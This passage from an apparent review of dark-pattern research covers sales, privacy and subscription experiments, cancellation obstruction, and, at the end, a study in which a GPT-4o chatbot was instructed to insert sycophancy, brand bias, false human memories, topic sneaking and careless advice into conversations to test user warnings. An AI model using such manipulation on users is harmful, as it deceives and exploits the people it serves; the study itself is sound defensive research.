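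The relation with education is less stable. In Study 2, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2 to 17.8 percent among people with at most a high-school diploma, and from 17.8 to 22 percent among people with at least a bachelor's degree. Luguri and Strahilevitz conclude that less educated people are again more susceptible, and the increase in the less educated group was indeed larger (10.6 points against 4.2). But that group started from a much lower rate and still accepted somewhat less often than the graduates when shown dark patterns. In Study 1, education had no significant relation to acceptance in the control group. If the control condition in Study 2 is the one neutral cell, the 7.2 percent also rests on only a handful of acceptances, and a few more would have shrunk the difference considerably.

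### People who try to protect themselves

In Study 2, Kugler and colleagues tested the argument, made by opponents of regulation, that consumers who care about an outcome will see through the tricks and avoid them. They used a simulated streaming service called "Air Studios". Participants had no particular reason to be on their guard, because the site showed real film titles and artwork and the researchers asked them to try it before its supposed launch. The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* gives the number of participants as more than 1,700, while the University of Chicago's computer science department says "over 1,500". The smaller figure may leave out participants the researchers excluded.

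During sign-up, participants made six decisions about privacy, such as whether to allow cookies or personalised advertising. Half were told to choose as they normally would, and the rest to protect their privacy as much as possible at every step. Within each half, some people saw plain screens and others saw dark patterns. Depending on the condition, the site used preselection, obstruction or nagging to discourage the protective choices, or made important information less prominent.

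When someone accepts an identity-theft plan in a sales experiment, researchers cannot tell from the click whether she wanted it. If participants are instructed to protect their privacy, agreeing to personalised advertising is a mistake by the standard of their task. Researchers can therefore count errors instead of acceptances, and use the plain screens to measure how many errors people make without manipulation.

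Obstruction, preselection, confusing wording and less prominent refusals all still worked on people who understood that their task was to protect their privacy and were trying to do so. Being given this task helped them somewhat, according to the University of Chicago.

The "some protection" that a privacy goal gives people could be a lower rate of consent overall or a smaller effect from dark patterns. In a hypothetical example, dark patterns raise consent from 60 to 80 percent among people who choose normally. If they raise it from 20 to 40 percent among people with the privacy goal, these people give away less data, but the tactics work on them just as well. If consent rises only from 20 to 25 percent, the goal has also made them harder to manipulate. Only this smaller rise would support the argument that motivated consumers can protect themselves, and even then some of them would fail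 to do so.

The experiment also tested nagging on its own, which Study 1 had not done. Repeating a request adds no information and does not hide the option to refuse, so more consent after repeated requests is good evidence that repetition itself works.

Luguri and Strahilevitz found a relation between education and susceptibility to the tactics. Kugler and colleagues found that the tactics affected people across incomes, ages and education levels. These findings are compatible, because a tactic can affect every group and still affect some groups more.

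The study has two limits as a model for paid offers. People often give away data without much thought, and they may look more closely at a screen when money is involved. The researchers also assigned the privacy goal, and participants lost nothing if they failed to meet it. Someone who is actually worried about her data might read more carefully. Still, a large majority forbade the sale of their data when they saw the option, and Kugler and colleagues report that a substantial minority did so despite dark patterns.

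## From clicking "accept" to committing money

In Study 1, charging $8.99 a month instead of $2.99 made no detectable difference to acceptance, although fewer people should want a service that costs more. Luguri and Strahilevitz set the prices further apart in Study 2, where 19.8 percent accepted at $8.99 and 17.3 percent accepted at $38.99, more than four times the price. If about half of the participants saw each price, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 5 percentage points, so the higher price put off few people and perhaps none.

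For every 1,000 people who saw the offer, a real seller would bill about $1,800 in the first month at the lower price and $6,700 at the higher one. Few products can quadruple in price and keep nearly all their buyers, which raises the question of what participants thought they were agreeing to.

### Why the price hardly mattered

One explanation is that the design influences the decision more than the price does. Someone trying to get past a series of screens may not think about the price, and about a fifth of the participants in Study 2 saw it only in small grey type. Another is that people planned to cancel. Both studies began with a free period, so the price wouldn't matter to anyone who intended to cancel before the first bill.

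Zac and colleagues favour a third explanation, that participants doubted they would ever be billed and so saw accepting as free, whatever the stated price. Nobody had entered a card number, and the bills were supposed to go to participants' home addresses.

Each explanation makes a different prediction. If design outweighs price, a higher price should reduce acceptance on a plain screen and matter less as the design becomes more pressuring. If people planned to cancel, price should start to matter once the free period is removed. If they doubted they would be billed, price should start to matter once they are asked for payment. All three may be partly true, but doubt about billing would most weaken the results as a guide to real sales, because many people who "accepted" would only have been clicking through a survey.

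Researchers have tried three ways of making the choice costly. Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants they would be billed later. Zac and colleagues sent participants to a payment page if they accepted. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026) paid participants a bonus for choosing in line with preferences they had stated earlier. Only the bonus involved real money, since the other two experiments charged nobody.

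### An offer followed by a payment page

The participants in the payment-page experiment came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They believed their task was to review the website of BeanStocks, a fictitious new service that supposedly used an algorithm to invest customers' money. Participants answered questions about their finances and personality, explored the site and rated its design. They then read a message confirming that their answers were safely submitted and inviting them to press "Tell Me More" to see an offer, which they were free to refuse.

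Zac and colleagues write that they chose this product partly because it involved an ongoing commitment, unlike buying a television. But participants had to decide how much to invest, with a minimum of £10, so the results describe buying an investment, not enrolling in a subscription.

Chance decided which version of the offer appeared in the pop-up window:

- The neutral version had a green button, "Proceed to payment", and a red one, "Reject".
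- The false hierarchy version was identical except that "Reject" was pale grey.
- The roach motel version had two screens on which people could only proceed to payment or ask for more information. A third screen asked why they did not want the product and finally let them refuse.
- The confirmshaming version worded the acceptance as an eager wish for high returns and the refusal as "No, I don't care about securing my future and earning high returns."

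People who accepted any version reached the same payment page, which contained no dark pattern. They chose an amount or cancelled, and the researchers then ended the experiment. A "payment" in this study means choosing an amount. Nobody had to complete their card details, and having to fetch a card would probably have stopped some of them.

| | Neutral | False hierarchy | Roach motel | Confirmshaming |
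|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 443 | 457 | 439 | 451 |
| Clicked to accept | 48.8% | 70.5% | 61.3% | 55.4% |
| Chose an amount | 7.9% | 15.1% | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| Share of clickers who chose an amount | 16.2% | 21.4% | 15.6% | 20.4% |
| Difference from neutral: click | – | 21.7 points | 12.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Difference from neutral: payment | – | 7.2 points | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |
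| Ratio to neutral: click | – | 1.44 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| Ratio to neutral: payment | – | 1.91 | 1.21 | 1.43 |

All three tactics raised the share of people who clicked "accept" by more than chance would easily explain. Only the grey button clearly raised the share who paid, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 11 percentage points. Confirmshaming's effect on payment had a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The interval for the roach motel runs from about −2 to 5 points, so it may have raised payments, lowered them or had no effect.

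With the three tactics combined, the odds of clicking were about 75 percent higher than in the control group (an odds ratio of about 1.75). Zac and colleagues mistakenly describe them as "174% higher" in an appendix.

Surprisingly, a change of colour had more effect here than two screens without a refusal button, both on clicks and on payments. In Study 2 and in the studies of cookie banners, obstruction had more effect than visual changes. Zac and colleagues explain that a faint button can look disabled. If so, the grey button worked mainly as obstruction, because people thought they could not refuse. But those people should then have cancelled on the payment page, where they could see how to do so, and people in this group were at least as likely to go on to pay as people in the control group. The results do not settle why the grey button worked so well.

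Zac and colleagues also don't make clear how they handled everyone who left. They counted people who closed the window after seeing the offer as refusing at both steps, which is the right choice for this kind of experiment. Yet they also list people who dropped out before the end as excluded, along with those who failed an attention check or shared a household with an earlier participant.

#### The trick question that failed

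The four groups in the table include 1,790 of the 2,252 people in the final sample. The other 462 saw a trick question, "Do you prefer not to accept the offer?" Clicking "No" accepted the offer. Anyone who clicked "Yes" was supposed to see a second, plainly worded window asking whether they wanted to buy the product.

Zac and colleagues watched recordings of participants' screens and found that the second window had often failed to appear. Some people reloaded the page, some went back and changed their answer, and some gave up. The researchers therefore left this group out of their main analysis.

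An appendix still compares the group with the control. About as many people in the group clicked to accept, but more of them chose an amount. Neither figure is reliable, because the fault changed what people saw and did. This is a loss, since a payment page is a good way to study trick questions. People who accepted by mistake discover it there and can cancel. The experiment could have shown how many of the accidental buyers in Study 2 would have cancelled if asked to pay.

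### Whether the payment step weakens the tactics

Zac and colleagues conclude that a payment step makes dark patterns less effective. They therefore see the greatest danger where a single click completes the purchase, as on a website that has stored the customer's card, and suggest that splitting a purchase into two decisions would protect people.

The effects did shrink in percentage points. Among 1,000 people, the grey button produced 217 additional clicks but only 72 additional payments. This difference matters to a regulator who wants to know how many people are harmed.

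But a gap measured in points shrinks at any step where people leave, even if that step doesn't undo the manipulation. In the control group, about five out of six people who clicked did not go on to choose an amount. If the same share had left in the false hierarchy group, the gap of 21.7 points would have shrunk to about 3.6. The actual gap was 7.2 points, twice that. Relative to the control group, the grey button's effect grew from 1.44 times as many clicks to 1.91 times as many payments. The ratio for confirmshaming also rose, from 1.14 to 1.43, and only the ratio for the roach motel fell slightly.

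A seller would see sales almost double with the grey button and would hardly conclude that the payment page had made it useless.

The rising ratios could be due to chance, so they are not proof that the payment step strengthens dark patterns. Only 35 people in the control group chose an amount, and a difference like the one between 16.2 and 21.4 percent of clickers would arise by chance about one time in eight. The data are consistent with a payment page that stops the same share of people in every group. Nothing in the data suggests that the page stops manipulated people more often than others, as it would have to do to weaken the effect of dark patterns.

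Zac and colleagues also suspect that the roach motel caused a backlash, because its effect on payments was too small to detect. In that group, 269 people clicked to accept and 42 of them chose an amount. At the control group's rate, 44 would have done so, and a difference of two is no evidence of a backlash. The effect was undetectable because so few people in any group paid.

#### What the extra clickers did

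The grey button produced about one additional payment for every three additional clicks, while in the control group one click in six led to a payment. If the button only turned refusals into clicks, the people who clicked because of it were about twice as likely to pay as those who clicked without it. They might have been expected to cancel when they saw the payment page.

Curiosity may account for part of this. The neutral button was labelled as leading to a payment page, which people could still leave without paying, so many of the 216 people who clicked in the control group may only have wanted to see the page. The grey button might also have affected people who would have clicked anyway, for example by making the investment seem like the normal choice. The pattern may also be due to chance, since so few people paid.

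The same curiosity makes the first click a poor stand-in for a one-click purchase. Participants knew another step would follow. If the click itself had cost them £10, fewer would have clicked, with or without a dark pattern. To test the claim about stored cards, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a button that completes the purchase or one that leads to a payment page. Everyone who accepted in this experiment saw the payment page, so there is no one-click group for comparison.

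#### Financial knowledge

Participants also answered four questions testing their knowledge of topics such as compound interest, inflation and bond prices. In the control group, each additional correct answer was associated with a payment rate 3.8 percentage points lower. This relationship disappeared with dark patterns, and with the grey button it reversed, so that people who knew more were more likely to pay.

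Zac and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people may have found an investment product more attractive, but knowledgeable people in the control group were less likely to pay. Their other suggestion, that general knowledge helps little with an unfamiliar kind of product, does not fit that result either. Financial knowledge may protect people only when the screen is plain. The finding needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it, because the researchers examined many such relations and the four questions did not measure a single skill very reliably.

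#### What the payment page says about price

The fall from 48.8 to 7.9 percent in the control group shows that clicking "accept" is a poor measure of willingness to pay. It makes the third explanation of the price puzzle more plausible, because many people will accept an offer before they have to commit any money. It does not confirm that explanation, because everyone in the experiment faced the same £10 minimum, and we don't know whether a £50 minimum would have deterred them. The click was also a different kind of decision from acceptance in Study 1 and Study 2, where accepting was the last step.

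Zac and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may still have doubted that the offer was real. The website had no account setup, disclaimers or contract. But it presented the product as an innovation from an academic institution, which may have made people more trusting than they would be of an unknown company.

### Paying people to follow their own preferences

Neither a future bill nor a payment page shows whether buying was a mistake. Some of the 69 people who chose an amount after seeing the grey button may have been glad to invest. Bogliacino and colleagues address this by finding out what something is worth to a person, then offering a trade that is bad by that person's own standard. Their first study, the European Commission's experiment with two entertainment packages, had 7,430 participants in Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden.

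It worked as follows:

1. Participants stated how much data protection was worth to them, on a scale from €0 to "€5 or more" in steps of 50 cents. They did the same for four other features, such as access to new films, so that the purpose was not obvious.
2. They repeated one of their answers from memory, for a small reward, and filled in a personality questionnaire.
3. They chose between two packages with equivalent features. One protected their data. The other allowed the company to sell the data to third parties and came at a lower price.
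4. They earned 10 points, worth €5, if their choice agreed with the value they had stated, and 1 point, worth 50 cents, if it did not.

The researchers set the discount for giving up data protection €2.50 below each person's own valuation of it, so anyone who accepted would end up €2.50 worse off. Someone who valued data protection at €4 would be offered a discount of €1.50, and someone who valued it at €4.50 would be offered €2.

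Let *M* be the value a person puts on data protection and *p* the extra price of the package that includes it. A choice is inconsistent if the person gives up the protection when *M* > *p*, or pays for it when *M* < *p*. Here *p* = *M* − €2.50, so giving it up is always the worse choice. This assumes that people prefer more money to less, and that the value of data protection does not depend on what else is in the package.

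An interface fails the test if it produces a higher share of inconsistent choices than a plain one. Bogliacino and colleagues argue that this test is fairer to companies than one based on whether an interface changes behaviour. Suppose most customers would benefit from a cheaper contract but stay with their old one out of habit. A website that makes the cheaper contract the default will change many decisions but correct more mistakes than it causes, so it should pass.

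#### Three designs under test

The dark patterns all favoured the package without data protection. *Hidden information* put the sentence about data behind three dots that people had to click. An emotional message told people not to waste time searching for something to watch and promised personal suggestions. A personalised version added a picture of friends watching television together for extroverts, or of a person relaxing alone for introverts.

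Half of the participants also worked under time pressure, losing money for every second they took. The other half earned an extra point for explaining their choice in writing, which slowed them down. This second group took 144 seconds on average to decide, compared with 24 seconds for the group under time pressure.

In the second study, 409 people in Italy received randomly assigned valuations instead of stating their own. They earned the total value of their package minus its price, so a bad choice reduced their earnings. The discount varied but was always smaller than the value assigned to data protection.

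| | Study 1, with time to explain | Study 1, time pressure | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent choices with the plain design | 37.8% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| Hidden information | +12.3 points | +5.8 points | +42.6 points |
| Emotional message | +6.0 points | +4.2 points | +17.0 points |
| Emotional message with matching picture | +9.8 points | +5.5 points | not tested |
| Similar message in favour of data protection | not tested | not tested | −15.8 points |

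All of these effects are statistically significant except the effect of the emotional message under time pressure. Hidden information had the largest effect in every column, as it did among the texts in Luguri and Strahilevitz's Study 2. In the Italian experiment, it also reduced average earnings from 4.1 to 2.9 points.

The effects in the larger study were smaller under time pressure, although one might expect hurried people to be easier to manipulate. Bogliacino and colleagues suggest that time pressure alone had led the most susceptible people to choose badly, which left fewer people for the dark patterns to influence.

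#### A second chance that did not help

Some participants in the first study saw a summary of the package they had selected and could confirm or change their choice. If dark patterns work by making people act on impulse, this pause should have reduced inconsistent choices. Among participants who saw a dark pattern and had time to explain their choice, 47.3 percent chose inconsistently without the confirmation page and 46.6 percent with it. Under time pressure, the page lowered the rate by about two points, which could be due to chance.

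This counts against the idea that two decisions protect people better than one. Most people apparently give the same answer when a confirmation page repeats the question. A payment page requires something new, because people have to choose an amount and pay it. Even so, the ratios show that the payment page reduced acceptance in general, but not clearly more among people whom a dark pattern had influenced.

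#### How much the errors show

With the plain design, more than a third of participants in both studies chose against their own interest. Since there were two packages, random guessing would be wrong half the time. An error rate of 37.8 percent would result if about three quarters of the participants guessed and the rest chose correctly.

The task was harder than it sounds. People had to do some arithmetic to compare the packages, because one was priced for three months and the other for twelve. Swapping the sides on which the prices appeared changed the error rate by 12 points, as much as hiding the information about data did. The final page also asked people only to select the package they preferred, without reminding them that the bonus depended on their earlier answers. Bogliacino and colleagues concede that this may have raised the number of inconsistent choices, but point out that every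 group saw the same instruction, so it cannot explain the differences between the designs.

They give a similar answer to the objection that people do not know precisely what data protection is worth to them. The bonus depended on the value that participants had stated, whether or not it was accurate, and everyone could repeat an earlier answer to within €1. The second study removed the problem by assigning valuations, and the dark patterns still worked. But its participants were no longer following their own preferences. They were carrying out a task with a correct answer, like the participants whom Kugler and colleagues told to protect their privacy.

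A more serious limit is that the correct answer was the same for everyone. The discount was always too small, so every participant should have chosen the package with data protection. The share of inconsistent choices is therefore the share who took the other package, and the test only measures which way a design pushes people. The message in favour of data protection passed because it pushed them towards the package that the researchers had made the better deal. Among people who cared little about their data, the same message would have caused errors. Even in the experiment, it did not detectably raise earnings, perhaps because the mistakes it prevented cost participants little.

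Some participants need a discount worth taking if the experiment is to distinguish a design that helps people choose from one that pushes everyone in the same direction. Bogliacino and colleagues came closer to this in an additional laboratory experiment with lotteries, where the better choice varied between decisions. Both the participants' stated preferences and their later choices affected how much real money they received. Their choices were inconsistent with their stated preferences 37 percent of the time with a plain design, and dark patterns raised this rate by only 4 points. When the two options were almost equally good, the rate was about 45 percent whatever the design. When one was clearly better, it was 32 percent with the plain design and 38 percent with dark patterns.

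## What happens after sign-up

Suppose three people accept the invented £8-a-month service after seeing the same manipulative screen. The first cancels before the first bill. The second forgets about it and pays £96 over the next year without using it. The third comes to like it and would buy it again. All three count equally toward the acceptance rate, although only the second has lost money on something she did not want.

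Researchers can use records of what customers do in the months after sign-up to tell these people apart. The sales experiments used invented products, so they produced no such records.

### Plans to cancel

Luguri and Strahilevitz could only ask people what they expected to do. In Study 2, participants who reported having accepted the plan rated how likely they were to cancel it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Of these, 73.7 percent answered 4 or higher, and 21.1 percent said they would definitely cancel. The first figure does not show that regret was widespread, because 4 is the middle of the scale and so includes people who were undecided.

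The question about cancelling also missed everyone who had accepted the plan without knowing it. For the others, saying they would cancel took no effort and may have been a way to save face after agreeing to something foolish. To actually cancel, they would have to remember before the bill arrived and then follow through. Data from real subscriptions show that people often fail to do this.

### A newspaper that varied automatic renewal

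Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, ran a field experiment with a large European newspaper. From May to August 2018, new readers who reached the paywall saw a randomly chosen trial offer. The analysis covers 1,389,869 readers and follows their subscriptions until April 2020. The offers differed in three ways:

- the trial either turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, or ended by itself unless the reader renewed;
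- it lasted two or four weeks;
- it was free or cost €0.99.

After the trial, the price for everyone was €19.99 a month for two months and €34.99 a month from then on. Readers had to enter their payment details before either kind of trial began. One of the eight groups could skip this step because of a technical error, so Miller and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

The renewal term was easy to see. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 people on a platform for paid online tasks, 98 identified which ones renewed automatically. The experiment therefore tested a default that people knew about, unlike Study 2, which showed the price in small grey type.

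#### Who stayed away

Very few readers subscribed at all, so the results are easiest to read per 100,000 readers:

| Per 100,000 readers | Trial ends by itself | Trial renews automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Took a trial offer during the trial period | 201 | 99 |
| Bought any subscription during the trial period | 344 | 225 |
| Had a subscription at some point afterwards | 296 | 266 |

Automatic renewal reduced the number of people who bought any subscription during the trial period by 35 percent, and the number who ever subscribed during the study by 23 percent. Charging €0.99 for the trial instead of nothing reduced initial subscriptions by only 9 percent. Miller and colleagues estimate that the renewal term deterred as many people as adding about €4 to the trial price would. Doubling the trial's length had little effect on sign-ups.

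If everyone who accepts a renewing trial would also accept one that ends by itself, the renewal term kept away about a third of willing customers. Miller and colleagues conclude that these readers foresaw their own inertia. They estimate that about 46 percent of people are prone to inertia, but only about one in twelve of them fails to expect it. That share rises to about one in six when they define subscribers differently.

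People may also have declined the renewing trial because they expected cancelling to be unpleasant. Readers could not cancel with a click and had to phone the call centre, use a contact page, or send an email or a letter. The way to cancel was the same in every group, so the experiment cannot separate dread of the phone call from an expectation of forgetting about the trial. The estimated cost of cancelling, about 22 cents, suggests that dread of the call played a small part, but that estimate comes from a model with strong assumptions about how people plan ahead.

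#### Who stayed on

Readers offered automatic renewal were less likely to sign up, but they spent 20 to 38 percent more days as subscribers in the first months after the trial. The difference then shrank, and after about a year it reversed.

Some of these people would have chosen to renew anyway, so Miller and colleagues calculate a minimum for the number who would not. Suppose two groups of equal size see the offers. In the first, 100 people take the trial that renews automatically, and 50 are still subscribed a month later. In the second, 150 people take the trial that ends automatically, and 15 renew it. Even if all 15 would also have accepted the automatically renewing trial, only about 15 of the 100 people in the first group would have chosen to renew. At least 35 of the 50 are therefore subscribed only because the contract renewed itself.

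In the first month after the trial, this minimum in the actual data was 23.4 percent of the people who had signed up under automatic renewal. By the eleventh month, it was close to zero. Miller and colleagues infer from the speed of this decline that a person who no longer wants the subscription has an 86 percent chance of failing to cancel in any given month. At that rate, half of these people would still be paying after four to five months, and about one in six after a year. Even a firm intention to cancel is therefore a poor guide to when someone will leave.

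Inertia could also lead people who wanted to keep the newspaper to let a trial lapse. Some of the "excess" subscribers would then be satisfied customers. Miller and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the newspaper emailed a one-click renewal link and asked again whenever the reader returned to the paywall.

Among people who took a newspaper's two-week trial for €0.99, 85 were still subscribed afterwards through automatic renewal, and just over half of them did not visit the newspaper's site in the next two weeks. Of the 75 who renewed by choice, 91 percent visited, and they viewed well over twice as many pages as those renewed automatically. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because people who make the effort to renew are bound to be keen readers. But the pattern also holds across everyone who took the two trials. After the trial that renewed automatically, 47 percent were subscribed,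 compared with 16 percent after the trial that ended by itself, yet people who took the automatically renewing trial viewed slightly fewer pages on average (16 against 20). The extra subscriptions did not increase reading in the two weeks that the data cover.

Miller and colleagues estimate that a four-week trial of the newspaper persuaded only about one person in a thousand that it was worth the full price. Readers already knew the newspaper from its free articles, so a trial of an unfamiliar product might change more minds.

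#### What the newspaper earned

Automatic renewal brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader over the study, compared with average revenue of 29 cents. By month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. So the newspaper earned at least as much from fewer customers, many of whom paid without reading it.

Miller and colleagues suggest that a trial that ends by itself may serve both the newspaper and its readers better in the long run. The case is strong for readers. For the newspaper, it depends on benefits not counted in subscription revenue, such as advertising, and on the expectation that having more subscribers would pay off after the study ended. But in their simulation, a newspaper that used browsing history to choose each reader's offer would show automatic renewal to 11 percent of readers to maximize subscribers, and to 79 percent to maximize revenue.

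Readers who had seen the renewing offer were also 7 percent less likely to subscribe at any point after the trial period, when everyone could choose from the same contracts. Miller and colleagues call this "spite", a lasting dislike of a company that made an exploitative offer. A more mundane explanation is that the newspaper collected more people's email addresses and payment details through the trials that ended automatically, which made it easier to win those people back.

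### Inertia, obstruction and satisfaction

A customer who is still paying after six months may be satisfied, meaning that she would buy the service again today at the same price. She may instead be staying out of inertia, because cancelling takes an action she has not taken. Or she may have tried to cancel and been obstructed.

A customer who has forgotten that she is paying needs a different remedy from one who is struggling to cancel. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 addresses both problems. Among the duties that the UK government lists, reminders before a trial or long contract renews, and a 14-day period for changing one's mind afterwards, deal mainly with inertia. Requirements to make leaving straightforward, and to let anyone who signed up online leave online, deal with obstruction.

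Pearson's *Subscription traps* cites estimates by the UK's Department for Business and Trade that consumers spent £602 million on unwanted subscriptions after a trial rolled over to the full price, £573 million on subscriptions they had forgotten, and £382 million because cancelling was difficult. The categories are hard to separate, since many people presumably forget about a trial before it rolls over.

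Obstruction can also look like inertia. Someone who knows she will have to phone to cancel may put it off month after month and never call, and the records will show only that she did nothing. *Staying at the Roach Motel* cites a 2017 British survey in which people with mental health problems were three times as likely to avoid cancelling a service if they had to do it by phone.

#### Recording the obstacles

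Researchers can find out how hard it is to cancel a subscription by trying it themselves. For *Staying at the Roach Motel*, researchers posed as customers in Germany, the Netherlands, England, Texas and California. They subscribed to up to ten popular news sites in each country and then cancelled. The European customers also subscribed to the American sites, which let the researchers check whether companies treat people differently depending on where they live. They made more than 100 screen recordings of the whole process and kept the emails that arrived during and after cancellation.

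Anyone with a recording of a cancellation can count the screens and clicks, time the process and note each obstacle. Some news sites made customers call a representative, and others made them type a set phrase. The researchers compared the effort of leaving with the effort of joining. This is the right comparison for obstruction, because a long cancellation process means less if signing up took just as long.

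The law can change these processes quickly. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that cancelling Amazon Prime took at least six clicks. After complaints from consumer organisations, Amazon agreed in July 2022 to let European customers cancel with two clicks. American customers got the same option in April 2023. The Commission later adopted a general "click to cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down, according to Mondaq.

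Recordings measure the obstacles to cancelling but not how many customers those obstacles stop. The researchers were determined to cancel and had time to do it. An ordinary customer may give up at the second screen, or may find six clicks a minor nuisance.

### The missing experiment on cancelling

Researchers could isolate the effect of obstruction by randomly assigning subscribers who want to leave to an easy or a difficult cancellation process and counting how many succeed. No such experiment with paying customers appears to have been published. Companies can run this test on their own customers, but they have little reason to publish the results. Outside researchers would face an ethical problem, because some people would keep paying for a service they had tried to cancel, unless the researchers refunded them.

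The best available substitute uses payment cards. When a card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to give each subscription service the new card details, or the subscription lapses. Cards expire whether or not their owners still want a service, so a jump in cancellations when cards are replaced points to people who had been paying for something they did not want enough to renew. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) studied about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large American services. Cancellation rates were four times higher when a replacement card forced a decision, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University.

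A new card changes two things at once, however. It draws the customer's attention to the subscription, and it reverses the effort, so that leaving takes none and staying takes some. Einav and colleagues therefore fitted two separate models to the data:

- In the first, people find leaving easy but seldom think about it. They consider whether to continue in only 18 percent of months on average, and this raises the seller's revenue by 87 percent.
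- In the second, people think about it every month but find leaving a burden. This burden raises revenue by 120 percent.

Both models reproduce the main patterns well, so the data cannot show which is right. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, but they call their evidence circumstantial. Individual services also differ widely from the average. In the first model, their increase in revenue ranges from 14 percent to more than 200 percent.

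These figures probably overstate what sellers gain. Einav and colleagues treat the set of people who signed up as fixed and assume that nobody thinks about future inertia when signing up. The newspaper experiment shows that many people do, and that automatic renewal deters some people from signing up. Some lapses after a card replacement may also be accidents. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more returned within the 25 months of the study.

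Research Live's *How ‘sludge’ joined our vocabulary* describes a study in *The Economic Journal*. When subscriptions ended by default, 99.8 percent of customers left, but only 36.4 percent left when they had to act. This gap of 63 percentage points compares having to act with having to do nothing, so it does not show how much worse a difficult cancellation is than an easy one.

There is strong evidence that inertia keeps people in unwanted subscriptions, but only indirect evidence about the effect of making cancellation difficult. Study 2 and the cookie experiments showed that obstacles change choices at sign-up. Obstacles to cancelling may matter less, because the person is losing money every month and has already decided to leave, or more, if the company can make them wait on the phone.

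### Outcomes to count

Four outcomes would let researchers separate inertia from obstruction in a subscription experiment:

- **Attempted cancellation** is the first recorded step towards leaving, such as opening the cancellation page or writing to customer service.
- **Completed cancellation** means that the company has confirmed the end of the contract and stops charging.
- **Time to cancel** has two parts. The time from sign-up to the first attempt reflects inertia, along with however long the person was satisfied. The time from the first attempt to completion reflects obstruction.
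- **Months paid without use** are months in which the customer paid but never opened the service.

A business that breaks New York City's cancellation rule may have to repay whatever it charged after the customer first tried to cancel, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *No, Stop, Cancel, Unsubscribe*. Researchers can use the same sum to measure what obstruction costs.

Researchers should count all four outcomes per person who saw the offer. In the newspaper experiment, people who took the trial that renewed automatically were 13 times as likely to become paying subscribers for at least a month as people who took the trial that ended automatically. A researcher who looked only at people who signed up would have considered automatic renewal a great success and missed everyone it deterred from signing up.

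#### Equal sign-ups, unequal harm

In an invented experiment, two groups of 1,000 people see an offer for a service that costs £8 a month. The sign-up screens are identical, but one group can cancel with a click and the other must phone. In each group, 200 people sign up, and all are happy to pay for the first month. After that, 80 of these want to stay, 20 lose interest and forget about the service, and 100 try to cancel. All 100 succeed in the group that can click, while 40 succeed and 60 give up in the group that must phone. Nobody else leaves during the next five months.

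| | Cancel with a click | Cancel by telephone |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 200 | 200 |
| Tried to cancel | 100 | 100 |
| Succeeded | 100 | 40 |
| Still subscribed after six months | 100 | 160 |
| Of these, want the service | 80 | 80 |
| Unwanted months paid for | 100 | 400 |
| Unwanted spending | £800 | £3,200 |

The acceptance rate is 20 percent in both groups, so an experiment that ended at sign-up would find no difference. Yet unwanted spending is four times as high in the telephone group. Forgetting accounts for £800 in each group, and obstruction accounts for the remaining £2,400 in the telephone group.

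The same number of people in both groups want the service, but 80 percent of subscribers who must cancel by telephone stay for six months, compared with 50 percent of subscribers who can cancel with a button. A seller who looked only at retention would prefer the telephone and could present the higher figure as proof that customers like the service. Low cancellation indicates satisfaction only if people can leave easily and remember that they are paying.

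Asking customers about cancelling does not fully solve the problem. In The Harris Poll UK's *9 in 10 Brits say cancelling subscriptions is harder than signing up*, 89 percent of 1,000 adults thought signing up was easier than cancelling, but only 26 percent of recent cancellers had found the process difficult. If "recent cancellers" means people who succeeded, the 26 percent figure leaves out everyone who gave up. In the hypothetical telephone group, a survey of successful cancellers would miss the 60 people who did not get through and reach only the other 40.

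Recording attempted cancellations fills part of this gap, but it misses people who never try because they dread the call. Suppose that only 70 people in the telephone group had tried to cancel, and the other 30 had put it off. The records of those 30 would look like those of people who forgot. Only the comparison with the other group, where 100 tried, would show that the telephone had deterred them. This is a strong reason to assign the cancellation method at random, and to tell people about it at sign-up only if the experiment is also meant to measure who decides not to sign up because of it.

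Use is a workable measure for a newspaper or a streaming service, because someone who never opens the product gets little from it. It would fail for the identity-theft plan in Luguri and Strahilevitz's studies, because a customer can value protection she never needs, as with fire insurance. For such products, researchers could imitate the expiry of a payment card by asking a randomly chosen half of the subscribers, after some months, whether they want to continue, with equally easy buttons for staying and leaving. If many more people leave in that half than in the other, the other half's low cancellation rate doesn't show that those subscribers are satisfied.

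## What experiments with conversational AI have found

Researchers have begun to test dark patterns in live conversations with chatbots. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 American adults to five groups of 30. Everyone chatted with the same manipulative chatbot. One group had no protection, and the other four received different kinds of warning. Unlike the subscription experiments, which varied the manipulation, this preregistered experiment varied only the defence against it.

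### Dark patterns at fixed points in a chat

A conversation with a chatbot is an *adaptive treatment*, meaning that its content changes with what the participant says or does, whereas a web page shows the same words to everyone in a group. This makes a fair comparison difficult, because one participant might encounter ten dark patterns and another only two. Poonsiriwong and colleagues therefore fixed the position and type of each dark pattern in advance but used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to generate the wording.

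Participants first planned a week in Paris and then gathered material for a presentation about social media. The chatbot gave 28 replies in all, and ten of them had instructions to include a dark pattern. Each task contained five types:

- **Sycophancy:** a compliment on the user's judgement, followed by a suggestion.
- **Brand bias:** two or three warm sentences about one option and a single plain sentence about the other.
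- **Anthropomorphism:** a claim to a human memory or sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread.
- **Sneaking:** a topic the user had not raised, presented as if it followed from the question.
- **Harmful generation:** careless advice, such as putting client names from internal messages into the presentation.

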